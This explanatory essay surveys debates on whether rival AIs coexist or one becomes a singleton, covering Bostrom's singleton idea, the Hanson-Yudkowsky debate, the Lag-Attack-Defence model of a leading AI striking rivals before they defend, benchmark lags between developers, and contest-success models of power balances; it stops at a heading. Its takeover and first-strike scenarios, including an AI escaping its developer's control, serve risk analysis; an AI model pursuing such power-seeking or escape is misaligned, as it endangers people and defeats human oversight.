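# Can many AIs with opposing goals coexist, or does one end up with everything?

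## What would it mean for rival AIs to coexist stably?

Several very capable AI systems may one day pursue conflicting goals. They might hold one another in check, as states and firms often do, or one of them, or a group that has merged into one, might end up in control of everything. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued since the early 2000s about which is more likely. In this debate, an AI "wants" something if it picks the actions that bring it about, and the word implies nothing about what goes on inside the AI. Wanting in this sense is enough to make AIs rivals, because almost any goal requires computers, electricity, raw materials and freedom from interference.

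Much of the disagreement is over what "stable coexistence" means. People who expect it may mean that no AI will disappear, that the AIs won't fight, or that no AI will keep a lead. They may also be thinking of different timescales, from ten years to ten million.

### One agent or many

A *multipolar outcome* is a world in which several independent agents hold enough power that none controls the rest. The opposite, a *unipolar outcome*, is a world with a *singleton*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Under this definition, a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

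The term "singleton" covers much more than one machine ruling the Earth. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed almost invisible. A singleton can contain many kinds of agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom even counts a shared moral code, if everyone adopts it and it coordinates all of world society. But a government of the entire Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

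So the number of AIs does not settle whether a world is multipolar. A million copies of one system with the same goal could act as one agent, and a million rivals under a treaty that none of them can break may already be parts of a singleton. For multi-AI competition, Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, required that the systems have different goals, that each hold only part of the power to make and carry out decisions, and that none be able to destroy or control the others. The last condition is stricter than it needs to be. Two AIs that could each destroy the other, but could not survive the retaliation, would fail Wu's test, although neither controls the other and the world is plainly multipolar.

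In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute describes a spectrum from one superintelligent system under one global authority to a loose network of AIs, people and hybrids who cooperate through shared protocols and norms. A few governments, each with its own nationalised AI project, would fall in between.

The usual way for one agent to prevail over many is to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". Whether an agent has such an advantage always depends on its surroundings. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner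 may have to be safe from every attack that exists or that someone might later devise.

A side with this kind of advantage may choose not to use it. The standard example is the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945, which members of an online reading group discussed under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One of them thought that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities immediately and kept producing bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have defeated it. Grace added that even if a large country could have won that way, a small group would have found it hard. Wu is also sceptical, arguing that the gap between the two countries was not big enough. The United States never tried, and the case mostly shows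 how hard it is to tell whether a lead is decisive until somebody tries to use it.

In a *winner-take-all* contest, whoever comes first gets the whole prize, however narrow the margin. Many contests have smoother payoffs. The runner-up in a market, for example, loses some sales but stays in business. Competitors' beliefs about the payoffs also matter. In a 2008 exchange that appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that competitors share more information when they think in terms of smooth payoffs than when each wants to be first to a single great prize. Duettmann raises the possibility that rival powers may strike a project before it can take over, merely because they find it credible that it could. A race could therefore end in catastrophe because the competitors wrongly believed it was winner-take-all.

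### Opposed goals and zero-sum goals

Suppose one AI wants radio telescopes and another wants computers that search for prime numbers. Neither cares about the other's project, but both projects need metal and energy, and steel used in a telescope can't be used in a computer. Their goals are therefore opposed, but they are not *zero-sum*. In a zero-sum conflict, any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, so no change can benefit both.

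For example, suppose one AI wants to build telescopes and another wants to build computers. A telescope takes three units of metal and one of energy, and a computer takes one unit of metal and three of energy. Each AI starts with 24 units of both. Without trade, the first can build 8 telescopes before it runs out of metal, with 16 units of energy left over, and the second can build 8 computers before it runs out of energy, with 16 units of metal left over. If the first swaps 12 units of its energy for 12 units of the second's metal, they can build 12 telescopes and 12 computers.

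Trade does not remove the conflict. An AI that seized everything would have 48 units of metal and 48 of energy, and could build 16, compared with 12 through trade. If war used up no resources and left the loser with nothing, an AI that counted only its expected output would prefer war when it thought its chance of winning was above three in four. Damage from the fighting would raise that threshold. With equal odds, both sides do better to trade, even if they don't like each other or share any values.

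Two things can make the contest zero-sum again. First, an AI might have a goal that refers to its rival, such as wanting there to be fewer computers as an end in itself. Building such an AI seems odd, but not impossible. The second, more ordinary problem is that power is relative. The telescope builder and the prime searcher cannot both be stronger than the other, and if each believes it must be stronger to be safe, they are in a zero-sum contest over position, however compatible their final goals are.

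### Three things called stability

The weakest sense of stability is survival, meaning that no agent is eliminated. A second sense is peace. A third is that the distribution of power, when disturbed, returns to roughly where it was before.

Rival AIs could easily have some kinds of stability without others. Two blocs of AIs might fight for centuries without either destroying the other, which gives survival without peace. Two AIs might trade peacefully for just as long while one grows slightly faster than the other each year, which gives peace and, for a time, survival, but no return to the old distribution of power. The others might also gang up on an AI that has pulled ahead and destroy it, which spreads power evenly again but involves a war and the loss of one of the agents.

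The third sense matters most for whether one AI ends up with everything. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when pushed, while a marble on a flat table stays where it stops until the next push. The push stands for any shock to the distribution of power, such as one AI finding a better training method or losing a data centre. The slope of the bowl stands for a *restoring force*, a mechanism that shrinks an agent's advantage after a shock. Possible restoring forces include an alliance of the weaker AIs against the strongest and the leakage of the leader's discoveries to its rivals.

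A *balance of power* exists at a given moment if no agent can defeat all the others. Knowing that no AI can dominate at present therefore gives us little evidence about whether the balance will last. Similarly, a marble at rest on a flat table looks just like a marble at rest in a bowl, but a long enough run of random pushes will take the one on the table to the edge. The bowl returns its marble to the center after small pushes, though a big enough shock can still send it over the rim.

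Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might remain stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenger early. A multipolar world has no such guarantee, because each new shock could end it. Any claim that such a world is stable therefore needs a time span. Otherwise, people who agree on the risk of collapse could still disagree about whether to call it stable. With a constant 1 per cent chance of collapse each year, a balance has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a decade and about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

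### How a world of many AIs can end

A multipolar world can end in four main ways. The most discussed is *conquest*, in which one AI disables or subdues its rivals by force, for example by sabotaging the computers they run on. Whether it can do this in time depends largely on how long a first strike takes to work compared with the *lag*, the time by which one AI trails another in reaching a given level of capability.

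One AI may also outgrow the rest without attacking anyone. If its share of the world's computers, factories and energy keeps rising, the others will eventually survive only because it lets them, and it will then have both of Bostrom's powers.

A *merger* ends the rivalry by agreement. The AIs build or become a single successor, called a *compromise agent*, that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals. Something similar could happen without negotiation. Bostrom imagines that all sufficiently advanced minds might come to accept the same fundamental values, in which case they would together form a singleton.

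Finally, coexistence can end in mutual ruin. Bostrom thinks only a singleton may be able to solve certain problems, including arms races that could end in enormous destruction or even extinction. An AI that is far too weak to rule the world may still be strong enough to wreck it. If every party has weapons that destructive, the balance between them can fail without producing a winner.

The prospect of one ending can also bring about another. An AI that expects its rival to outgrow it has a reason to attack while it still can, which may end in conquest or ruin. Conquest, outgrowing and merger all lead to a singleton, but they are very different for the AIs that lose their independence. The loser of a war may get nothing it wanted, while a party to a merger keeps a share, perhaps a large one. Whether one AI ends up with everything therefore depends both on whether control ends up in one place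 and on whose goals that control then serves.

### Who has argued what

Bostrom first used the word "singleton" informally in 2002 and set out the idea in his 2005 paper. His *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he judged "more likely true than not". He pointed to the long historical movement from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also thought that better surveillance would make a singleton easier to form, while cryptography would make some kinds harder.

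The best-known debate took place in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a *local takeoff*, in which one AI project leaves everybody else far behind within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, which makes it hard for a single team to get far ahead of everyone else, and he called the chances of anyone acquiring that sort of total power "rather small". Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor outdoes the others, such as how quickly information leaks and whether past wins help with the next one. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added several more, including how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He focused mostly on that feedback, but Hanson did not see why AIs should have more of it than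 human teams with good tools.

Hanson and Yudkowsky met again for a live debate in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. By then much of the argument was about how fast AI would improve. Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. But the speed of takeoff is a separate question from whether one AI ends up dominant. A slow takeoff makes a sudden conquest less likely, but it still leaves plenty of room for one AI to outgrow the rest.

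Wu's 2022 dissertation argues that none of the usual arguments makes domination by a single AI certain, and that nobody should neglect the possibility of competition among several. Wu expects such competition to be stable for "a significant amount of time" but explicitly does not claim that it would last forever. Taken literally, this is compatible with Bostrom's view, since both would be right if two centuries of competition ended in a singleton.

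Duettmann makes a more modest claim, that people have explored multipolar scenarios too little, both as something that might happen and as something to aim for. She does not try to prove that they are more likely or better. Her institute funds projects meant to bring about such a world, but her claim that people neglect these scenarios does not depend on that.

By January 2026, those who expect a multipolar outcome had also made a more definite forecast. On this view, the leading AI projects are too close together, and the returns to self-improvement probably too weak, for whichever project comes first to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A small number of AIs would then form a lasting oligopoly, in which the leader could beat any one rival but not several at once. This forecast is tentative and concerns the medium term.

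## Can the first powerful AI disable its rivals before they can defend themselves?

An AI that becomes dangerous before any other has a period in which no rival can resist it. To win by force, it has to prepare and carry out its attack within that period, or soon afterwards, before its rivals have defences. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this idea into a small mathematical model, the *Lag-Attack-Defence model*, in a draft for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety.

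### A race between two clocks

In the simplest case, there are two AIs, a leader and a laggard. Both seek power and plan strategically, and each knows whether it is ahead. The leader attacks as soon as it can, because a rival that could stop it is an obstacle to almost any plan. The laggard expects this and sets up a defence as soon as it can. The attack permanently disempowers the laggard if it comes before the defence is in place, and fails otherwise.

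The answer depends on four lengths of time. *Takeoff time* is how long an AI takes, after coming into existence, to start pursuing its goals on its own and become able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The *lag* here is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's. *Attack time* is how long the leader needs after takeoff to plan and carry out its attack, and *defence time* is how long the laggard needs to put up its defence.

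Start counting when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can strike once its takeoff time and its attack time have passed. The laggard starts later, so its defence is ready only after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. The leader therefore wins if

takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

attack time < lag + defence time.

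For example, suppose takeoff takes 100 days, the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. The leader can strike on day 130, but the laggard's defence is ready on day 118, so the attack fails. If takeoff took 1,000 days instead, the leader could strike on day 1,030 and the defence would be ready on day 1,018, still 12 days early. The length of takeoff therefore doesn't affect the outcome, provided it is the same for both AIs. This is odd, given how much of the debate since 2008 has been about the speed of takeoff.

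The rule favours the attacker. If a defence takes at least as long to build as an attack, the leader wins with any lead at all, because the laggard starts later. To survive, the laggard has to build its defence faster than the leader builds its attack, by more than the lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, even an instant defence comes too late, because the leader attacks before the laggard has finished its takeoff.

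### Two worked examples

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show two ways to get a probability from the model. One is to consider only how the three times rank by length. In four of the six possible rankings, either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, so the leader is certain to win.

Their example is someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defence time about half the attack time. Such a person might assign these probabilities:

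| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The probabilities of the four certain wins add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the leader may also win when the attack time is the longest of the three. For example, a 30-day attack succeeds if the lag is 20 days and the defence takes 15, for a total of 35, but fails if the lag is 15 days and the defence takes 3, for a total of 18.

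The other way is to give each time an average and a spread. In one of their examples, all three times follow normal distributions. The lag averages 15 with a standard deviation of 3, the attack time averages 30 with a standard deviation of 3, and the defence time averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The leader wins if the attack takes less time than the lag and the defence combined. Lag plus defence time minus attack time averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the three times are independent, the standard deviation of this total is √(9 + 1 + 9), or about 4.4. Zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, so the leader's chance of winning is about 0.003. With a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the chance is almost 1.

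Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose these inputs to show how the model works, not as estimates, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the average lag were 27 instead of 15, the leader's chance would rise from 0.003 to one half. Keeping the original averages but widening the standard deviations to 6 for the lag and 12 for the attack time would raise it to about 0.19. So 0.003 is the right figure only for someone who is sure of the times to within a few days, and nobody has grounds to be that sure.

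Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the attack time is probably shorter than the defence time and probably shorter than the lag. Either condition would be enough for the leader to win. For the defence time, they rely on cybersecurity research, where attackers seem to have the advantage at low levels of investment, though perhaps not at high ones. They expect the lag to be long if capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps, and shorter if many competing projects fill in the gaps between levels of capability.

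### When the AIs choose whether to attack

An AI that could win might still decide not to try. In a later version of the model, the leader compares the expected value of attacking with that of leaving its rival alone. Let *p* be its own estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed, and let *W*, *F* and *N* be the values it puts on winning, on a failed attack and on not attacking. It attacks if

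*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*, or equivalently *p* > (*N* − *F*)/(*W* − *F*).

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leading AI, peace 50 and a failed attack 40. It will then attack if it thinks its chance of success is greater than one in six. If retaliation made a failed attack worth −100, the threshold would rise to three in four. If a failed attack left the leader as well off as peace, any chance of success would be enough. Failure could also mean losing trade, since the rival might refuse to deal with an AI that had attacked it.

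Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack and the laggard will almost always defend, unless failure carries a substantial penalty. The case for defending is fairly clear, because the laggard would lose nearly everything if it were disabled, so even a small chance of having its defence ready in time makes the effort worthwhile. The case for attacking is less clear, because it depends on winning being worth far more to the leader than peace. Peace is worth less partly because a rival left alone could later overtake the leader and attack it. The two values would be much closer for an AI that could get most of what it wanted without a war. If peace were worth 90 in the example above, with a failed attack at 40, the threshold would be 83 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building AIs with bounded utility, which would have less to gain from eliminating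 their rivals.

The next version lets either AI attack or defend. A laggard's attack succeeds only if the lag plus its attack time is less than the leader's defence time. With a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 30, the leader would have to take more than 45 days to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this changes little. A laggard that attacks risks being hit first, and the leader has little reason to defend, because attacking and failing would leave it about as well off as defending successfully. But this last point assumes that a failed attack carries little penalty, so a heavy penalty would undermine it too.

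### Not knowing who leads, and having many rivals

An AI may not know whether it is the leader. It might be certain that it and its rival are six months apart, but think each is equally likely to be ahead. This makes attack less attractive, because a plan that would work if the AI were ahead usually fails if it is behind. Suppose attack takes 30 days and defence takes 20. An AI that is six months ahead then beats a rival that defends itself, while one that is six months behind has no chance, so an AI that considers both positions equally likely has a one-half chance of winning.

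An AI that is unsure whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, because a rival's attack may already be under way. But this helps only if the defence can be ready in time. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, an AI that is 15 days behind finishes its defence with 12 days to spare. If it is six months behind and an attack takes only days, it would be defeated before it could start its defence. Uncertainty could then protect it only by making the leader hesitate.

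A larger number of rivals also favours defence. To end up alone, the leader has to beat every one of them. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance against each rival, it would have a 59 per cent chance of beating all of them if there were five and a 35 per cent chance if there were ten. Attacking several at once may also take longer because the leader has to divide its resources. Each AI also has more potential attackers to defend against, and in the model a finished defence works against all of them.

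But the chances may not be independent. Suppose all the rivals need the same time to defend themselves and the leader can attack them all at once. Then only the closest rival matters, because an attack fast enough to beat it also beats those further behind. Ten rivals whose shared software has an undiscovered flaw may be no safer than one. Extra rivals help most when they are close to the leader, when they spread its resources thin, or when they need different kinds of attack.

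### How far to trust the model

We can drop the assumption that both takeoffs last equally long. The gap between their finishing times is then the lag plus the laggard's takeoff time minus the leader's. Suppose the leader's takeoff takes 90 days, and the laggard starts 15 days later but needs only 60. The laggard then finishes 15 days before the leader. This could happen if the laggard had more computers or could copy what the leader had already worked out. It could also happen if the leader were slowed by an *alignment tax*, a loss of capability that comes from keeping an AI's goals in line with what humans want.

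Permanent defeat is a much stronger assumption. In the model, an attack either removes its target for good or does nothing, and a finished defence stops every later attack. Real cyberattacks are rarely so final. A rival with backups in several countries might return within a month, and a defence that had worked before might fail months later against a new method. A multipolar outcome in the model therefore means only that the first strike fails. If attacks could be repeated, either the leader or the laggard might get another chance whenever it found a new method.

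The all-or-nothing outcomes also mean that only the timing of takeoff matters in the Lag-Attack-Defence model, not its shape. Bostrom had argued that the shape does matter. In his example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it mostly drives its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its follower reached even the earlier point. In the model, this makes no difference unless it changes one of the times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape would matter if the chance of winning depended on relative capability, which seems more realistic.

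In the model, the laggard also starts work on its defence only after its own takeoff. But its developer, its government and weaker AIs could all start earlier, for example by finding and repairing flaws in the computers it will run on. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend this kind of head start. If starting early saves 20 days, the leader needs to strike 20 days sooner, and enough preparation could cancel out the lag entirely. Finding the flaws would not be enough, because defence time includes the wait until everyone has installed the repairs.

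Finally, the AIs in the model cannot make deals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that each side has reason to misrepresent its strength, and that a leader could still attack after extracting concessions. Goldstein's later paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a bargaining model of war to conflicts between AIs and humans. If rival AIs could make agreements that hold, the leader might prefer trade to an attack even when it expected to win.

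### Can self-improvement outrun a rival?

The leader may also use its head start to become more capable. In many scenarios with a single winner, it does this through *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses its greater ability to make the next improvement. A short lead can become overwhelming this way only if capability doubles in much less time than the length of the lead.

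If two AIs follow the same path of exponential growth, one some months behind the other, the leader's capability stays a constant multiple of the laggard's. That multiple is 2 to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. With a lag of seven months, the leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every seven months, and 128 times as capable if it doubles every month. If growth slows as the AIs improve, the laggard gradually catches up.

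Very short doubling times are hard to reach with current methods. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a leader that had to train a whole new system for each round of improvement would complete one or two rounds in seven months, and none in seven weeks. It might also need more chips, power and data centres, which take months or years to obtain however capable the AI is.

Long training runs don't rule out faster progress. An AI can rewrite its tools, its memory and the other software around the trained model without retraining the model. Future AIs may also learn continuously, as people do. Nobody knows how far such improvements can go. So the length of training runs is good evidence against AIs improving themselves within hours by today's methods, but much weaker evidence about AIs that improve in other ways.

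A leader may not need an overwhelming advantage. If its cyberattack takes two weeks and its rivals need a month to secure their systems, the leader can win without its capabilities doubling even once. But an AI that is a hundred times as capable by some measure may still be too slow to stop a rival that secured its computers long ago. Fast self-improvement makes a successful first strike more likely, mainly because a more capable AI would probably need less time to prepare one.

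### How close are the leading developers?

The gaps between published models give a rough idea of the lag. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 more models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

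Some of these changes of leader, though, were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, until OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98. OpenAI was therefore ahead for 194 days in a row, much longer than the median suggests. Epoch also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error.

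The leading models had very close scores on the index in mid-2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.29. Anthropic nearly matched it 47 days later, at least on these tests, with Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.00. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 0.29-point gap is equal to about a week of progress.

The gaps are longer further down the rankings. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. This counts an open model as having caught up if the older closed model is no longer clearly better. If the open model has to score higher,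 the gap was six months.

Gaps in cyber ability matter more directly for a digital first strike. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from an earlier lag of six to ten months. In October 2026 an entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The two ranges come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October. AISI also found that two closed models from April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. If such jumps are common, the gap could widen suddenly.

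AISI treats the gap as time to prepare. While only closed models have the newest abilities, defenders with access to them can repair their systems before others get the same abilities without safeguards. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, by contrast, the lag helps the attacker, because the most advanced AI is the attacker. Whether a long lag is dangerous therefore depends on who controls the most advanced AI and whether it resists control.

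All of these comparisons may understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot practise on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, reports that the gap on Epoch's index has been three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, but warns that tests with simple, standardised setups leave out the tools that developers train their models to use.

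Even an exact figure for the lag would not tell us who wins, because the outcome also depends on how long attack and defence take, which these figures don't measure. A seven-week lag is short for a company trying to corner a market, but it would be long enough for an AI that could disable its rivals in five weeks, whatever they did after their own takeoff. If an attack took a year to prepare, even a seven-month lag would leave the laggard five months after its takeoff to put up a defence.

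### What release dates leave out

Epoch notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its table lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. The released version may have differed from the one announced in December, but anyone relying only on release dates would not have known that OpenAI already had such a system.

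If every developer waited equally long before release, the delays would cancel out, just as equal takeoff times do in the model. If the leader waits four months and its rival releases at once, the true lag is four months longer than the public one. If the rival waits instead, the true lag is shorter than the public one, and the apparent leader may not be ahead. Public data does not show which of these cases is real. The delays may well grow once companies think their best models are too dangerous to sell.

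The lag between companies also differs from the lag between independent AIs. One company may run several AIs with different goals, with no lag between them. Two companies could also end up with AIs that cooperate as one, for example because one company has stolen and deployed a copy of the other's model. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, a "released" AI is one that is pursuing its own goals, so releasing a product doesn't count. An AI that escaped its developer's control might be the first to pursue its own goals even if it started well behind the world's best model.

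Benchmark scores also leave out computing resources. If two AIs have the same score but one runs on a thousand times as many chips, that one is stronger, because it can search for flaws in many systems at once and keep copies of itself in many places. An open-weight model that has caught up with last year's leader on every test may still run on only a few rented computers.

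## If no AI can win today, will the balance last?

Suppose every first strike has failed, or nobody has tried one, and two AIs remain. One holds 60 per cent of the world's computers, factories and energy, and the other holds 40 per cent. Neither can defeat the other, but they still fight on a small scale, by stealing chips, sabotaging power lines and breaking into each other's data centres. Each round moves some resources from one to the other. After a hundred rounds the split might be 50–50, 60–40 or 99–1, and we can't predict which from the stalemate at the start.

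The economics of conflict offers a way to tell whether a balance will last. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) studied *anarchy*, a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Each participant divides its resources between producing and fighting. Hirshleifer thought that anarchy is a fragile kind of order that lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise the system may collapse into a hierarchy, or into a formless condition he called "amorphy".

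### How one round affects the next

A *contest success function* is a formula that turns the fighting efforts of rivals into shares of the prize or chances of winning. The most common one, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, credits to the economist Gordon Tullock, uses the ratio of the efforts:

A's share / B's share = (A's effort / B's effort)ᵐ

The exponent *m* is the *decisiveness* of the contest. If A puts in twice as much effort as B, A gets about 1.4 times B's share when *m* is 0.5, twice when *m* is 1, and four times when *m* is 2. As *m* grows without limit, the side with slightly more effort takes everything.

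Now suppose that both AIs spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting. The fraction cancels out, so the ratio of their efforts is just the ratio of their resources. If the result of each round decides what they have to spend in the next, then

new ratio = (old ratio)ᵐ

Each round therefore multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by *m*. If *m* is below 1, the logarithm shrinks towards zero and the shares become more equal. If *m* is above 1, the logarithm grows, and so does any lead. The table shows the ratio between the two AIs, with the larger one's share in brackets.

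| Round | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.50 (60%) | 1.50 (60%) | 1.50 (60%) |
| 1 | 1.22 (55%) | 1.50 (60%) | 1.84 (65%) |
| 2 | 1.11 (53%) | 1.50 (60%) | 2.49 (71%) |
| 3 | 1.05 (51%) | 1.50 (60%) | 3.93 (80%) |
| 6 | 1.01 (50%) | 1.50 (60%) | 101 (99%) |

The three columns start from the same stalemate. When *m* is 0.5, the split tends to return to balance after a shock. When *m* is 1, it stays wherever the last shock left it. When *m* is 1.5, any shock pushes the split away from balance, and it keeps moving away.

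Nobody knows the value of *m* for a conflict between AIs. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in their survey *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no empirical estimates of such functions even for human conflicts. They also mention that economists often assume *m* is at most 1 for technical reasons. Models that make this assumption can't be evidence that real balances restore themselves, because the assumption rules out the cases where a lead helps a side get further ahead.

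The formula can also represent each side's chance of winning the whole prize. With *m* at 0.5, the AI with 40 per cent of the resources would then have a 45 per cent chance of taking everything. One such fight leaves a single winner whatever the value of *m*, and a low *m* only makes luck matter more. So low decisiveness protects a balance only if each fight is over a small part of what the rivals own.

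### A balance can be stable without being equal

The AIs may not spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting. Suppose A always spends twice as large a fraction as B, and *m* is 0.5. If *r* is the ratio of A's resources to B's, the next ratio is √(2*r*), which stays the same only when *r* is 2. If a disaster cut A down to B's size, the ratio would rise from 1 to 1.41, then 1.68, then 1.83, approaching 2 again. The restoring force therefore pulls the two AIs away from equality.

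The long-run ratio rises steeply with *m*. If A spends twice as large a fraction as B, it ends up with 8 times B's resources when *m* is 0.75 and 512 times when *m* is 0.9. Even when *m* is below 1, then, a balance can leave one AI with more than 99 per cent of everything.

An equal split is fragile if nothing pushes it back toward equality after a shock. If two AIs each have half the resources, spend the same fraction of them and *m* is 1.5, the split stays at 50–50 until something disturbs it. If a shock makes it 51–49, it will be about 91–9 ten rounds later. A world that keeps returning to a split of two-thirds and one-third is much safer for the weaker AI, although it looks worse to someone who compares only the current distributions.

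The more capable AI may put less into fighting than its rival does. If it can produce more with each chip, it gives up more production when it uses that chip to fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that, for this kind of reason, a more productive party can end up with a smaller share. A very productive AI may therefore lose ground to a rival that is good at little except taking things, unless it is willing to cut production to defend itself.

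### Enough income to survive

Hirshleifer's second condition is that incomes stay above a viability minimum. For an AI, this might be the cost of electricity, repairs and replacement chips. An AI whose income falls below this minimum can't keep running, even if nobody attacks it.

The simpler contest in Hirshleifer's 1989 paper, where rivals spend resources to win a prize of fixed value, shows how this condition works. If *N* identical rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each chooses the spending that maximises its own expected gain, each will spend *mV*(*N* − 1)/*N*².

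If two rivals compete for a prize of 100 and *m* is 1, each spends 25 and expects to win 50, so it keeps 25. With ten rivals, each spends 9 and expects to win 10, so it keeps only 1. If *m* were 0.5, each of the ten would spend 4.5 and keep 5.5. Higher decisiveness makes fighting more rewarding for each rival, but when they all fight harder in response, each keeps less.

Suppose an AI needs 5 units to keep running. Ten AIs could then survive when *m* is 0.5. When *m* is 1, some would fail, which would leave more for the others. Once four were left, each would keep 6.25 units, and the failures could stop. So a viability minimum can greatly reduce the number of AIs without leaving one in charge. When *m* is 1, two AIs could both survive unless each needed more than 25 units.

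A tendency to return to equal shares doesn't protect the AIs here, because equal shares may all be too small to survive on. It could even make things worse, since ten equal AIs might all fail at about the same time, while some AIs in an unequal group would have reserves.

### When the gap matters more than the ratio

The ratio formula has a strange consequence. If neither side spends anything on fighting, either could take the whole prize by spending a tiny amount. Peace is therefore impossible if each side takes the other's spending as given. Hirshleifer thought this was a serious flaw, since peace and surrender do sometimes happen. He proposed a second formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the efforts:

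A's share / B's share = exp[*k* × (A's effort − B's effort)]

Here *k* sets the decisiveness, and exp means *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power in the brackets. If *k* is 0.04 and the efforts are 60 and 40, A gets 69 per cent. It gets the same share if the efforts are 600 and 580, while the ratio formula with *m* at 1 would give it only 51 per cent. A side that makes no effort still gets about 2 per cent against an effort of 100.

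With this formula, both sides may do best to spend nothing. In Hirshleifer's example, *k* is 0.04, the prize is worth 100 to each side, and they share it equally without fighting. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing but still gets almost 7 per cent of the prize.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to fit an open battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons that never lose their effect. The difference formula fits better when there are places to hide, when information is poor, and when victors become tired or distracted. AIs might not get tired, but a defeated AI might survive as copies hidden on computers its enemy hasn't found, which is a reason to prefer the difference formula.

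That would not always make the balance more secure. If each AI in the 60–40 split spends a quarter of its resources on fighting and *k* is 0.04, the outcome depends on their total resources. With 100 units in total, their efforts are 15 and 10, and the gap narrows to 55–45. With 400 units, their efforts are 60 and 40, the next split is 69–31, and the gap keeps widening until the larger AI has about 98 per cent.

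These two cases differ only in the size of the world economy. If AIs make that economy grow quickly and *k* stays fixed, a balance that used to recover from shocks could stop doing so, even if neither side changes its behaviour. But *k* might well fall as arsenals grow, because a gap of 20 missiles matters less when each side has thousands. The ratio formula may then be the better guide again.

### Why weaker players stop investing

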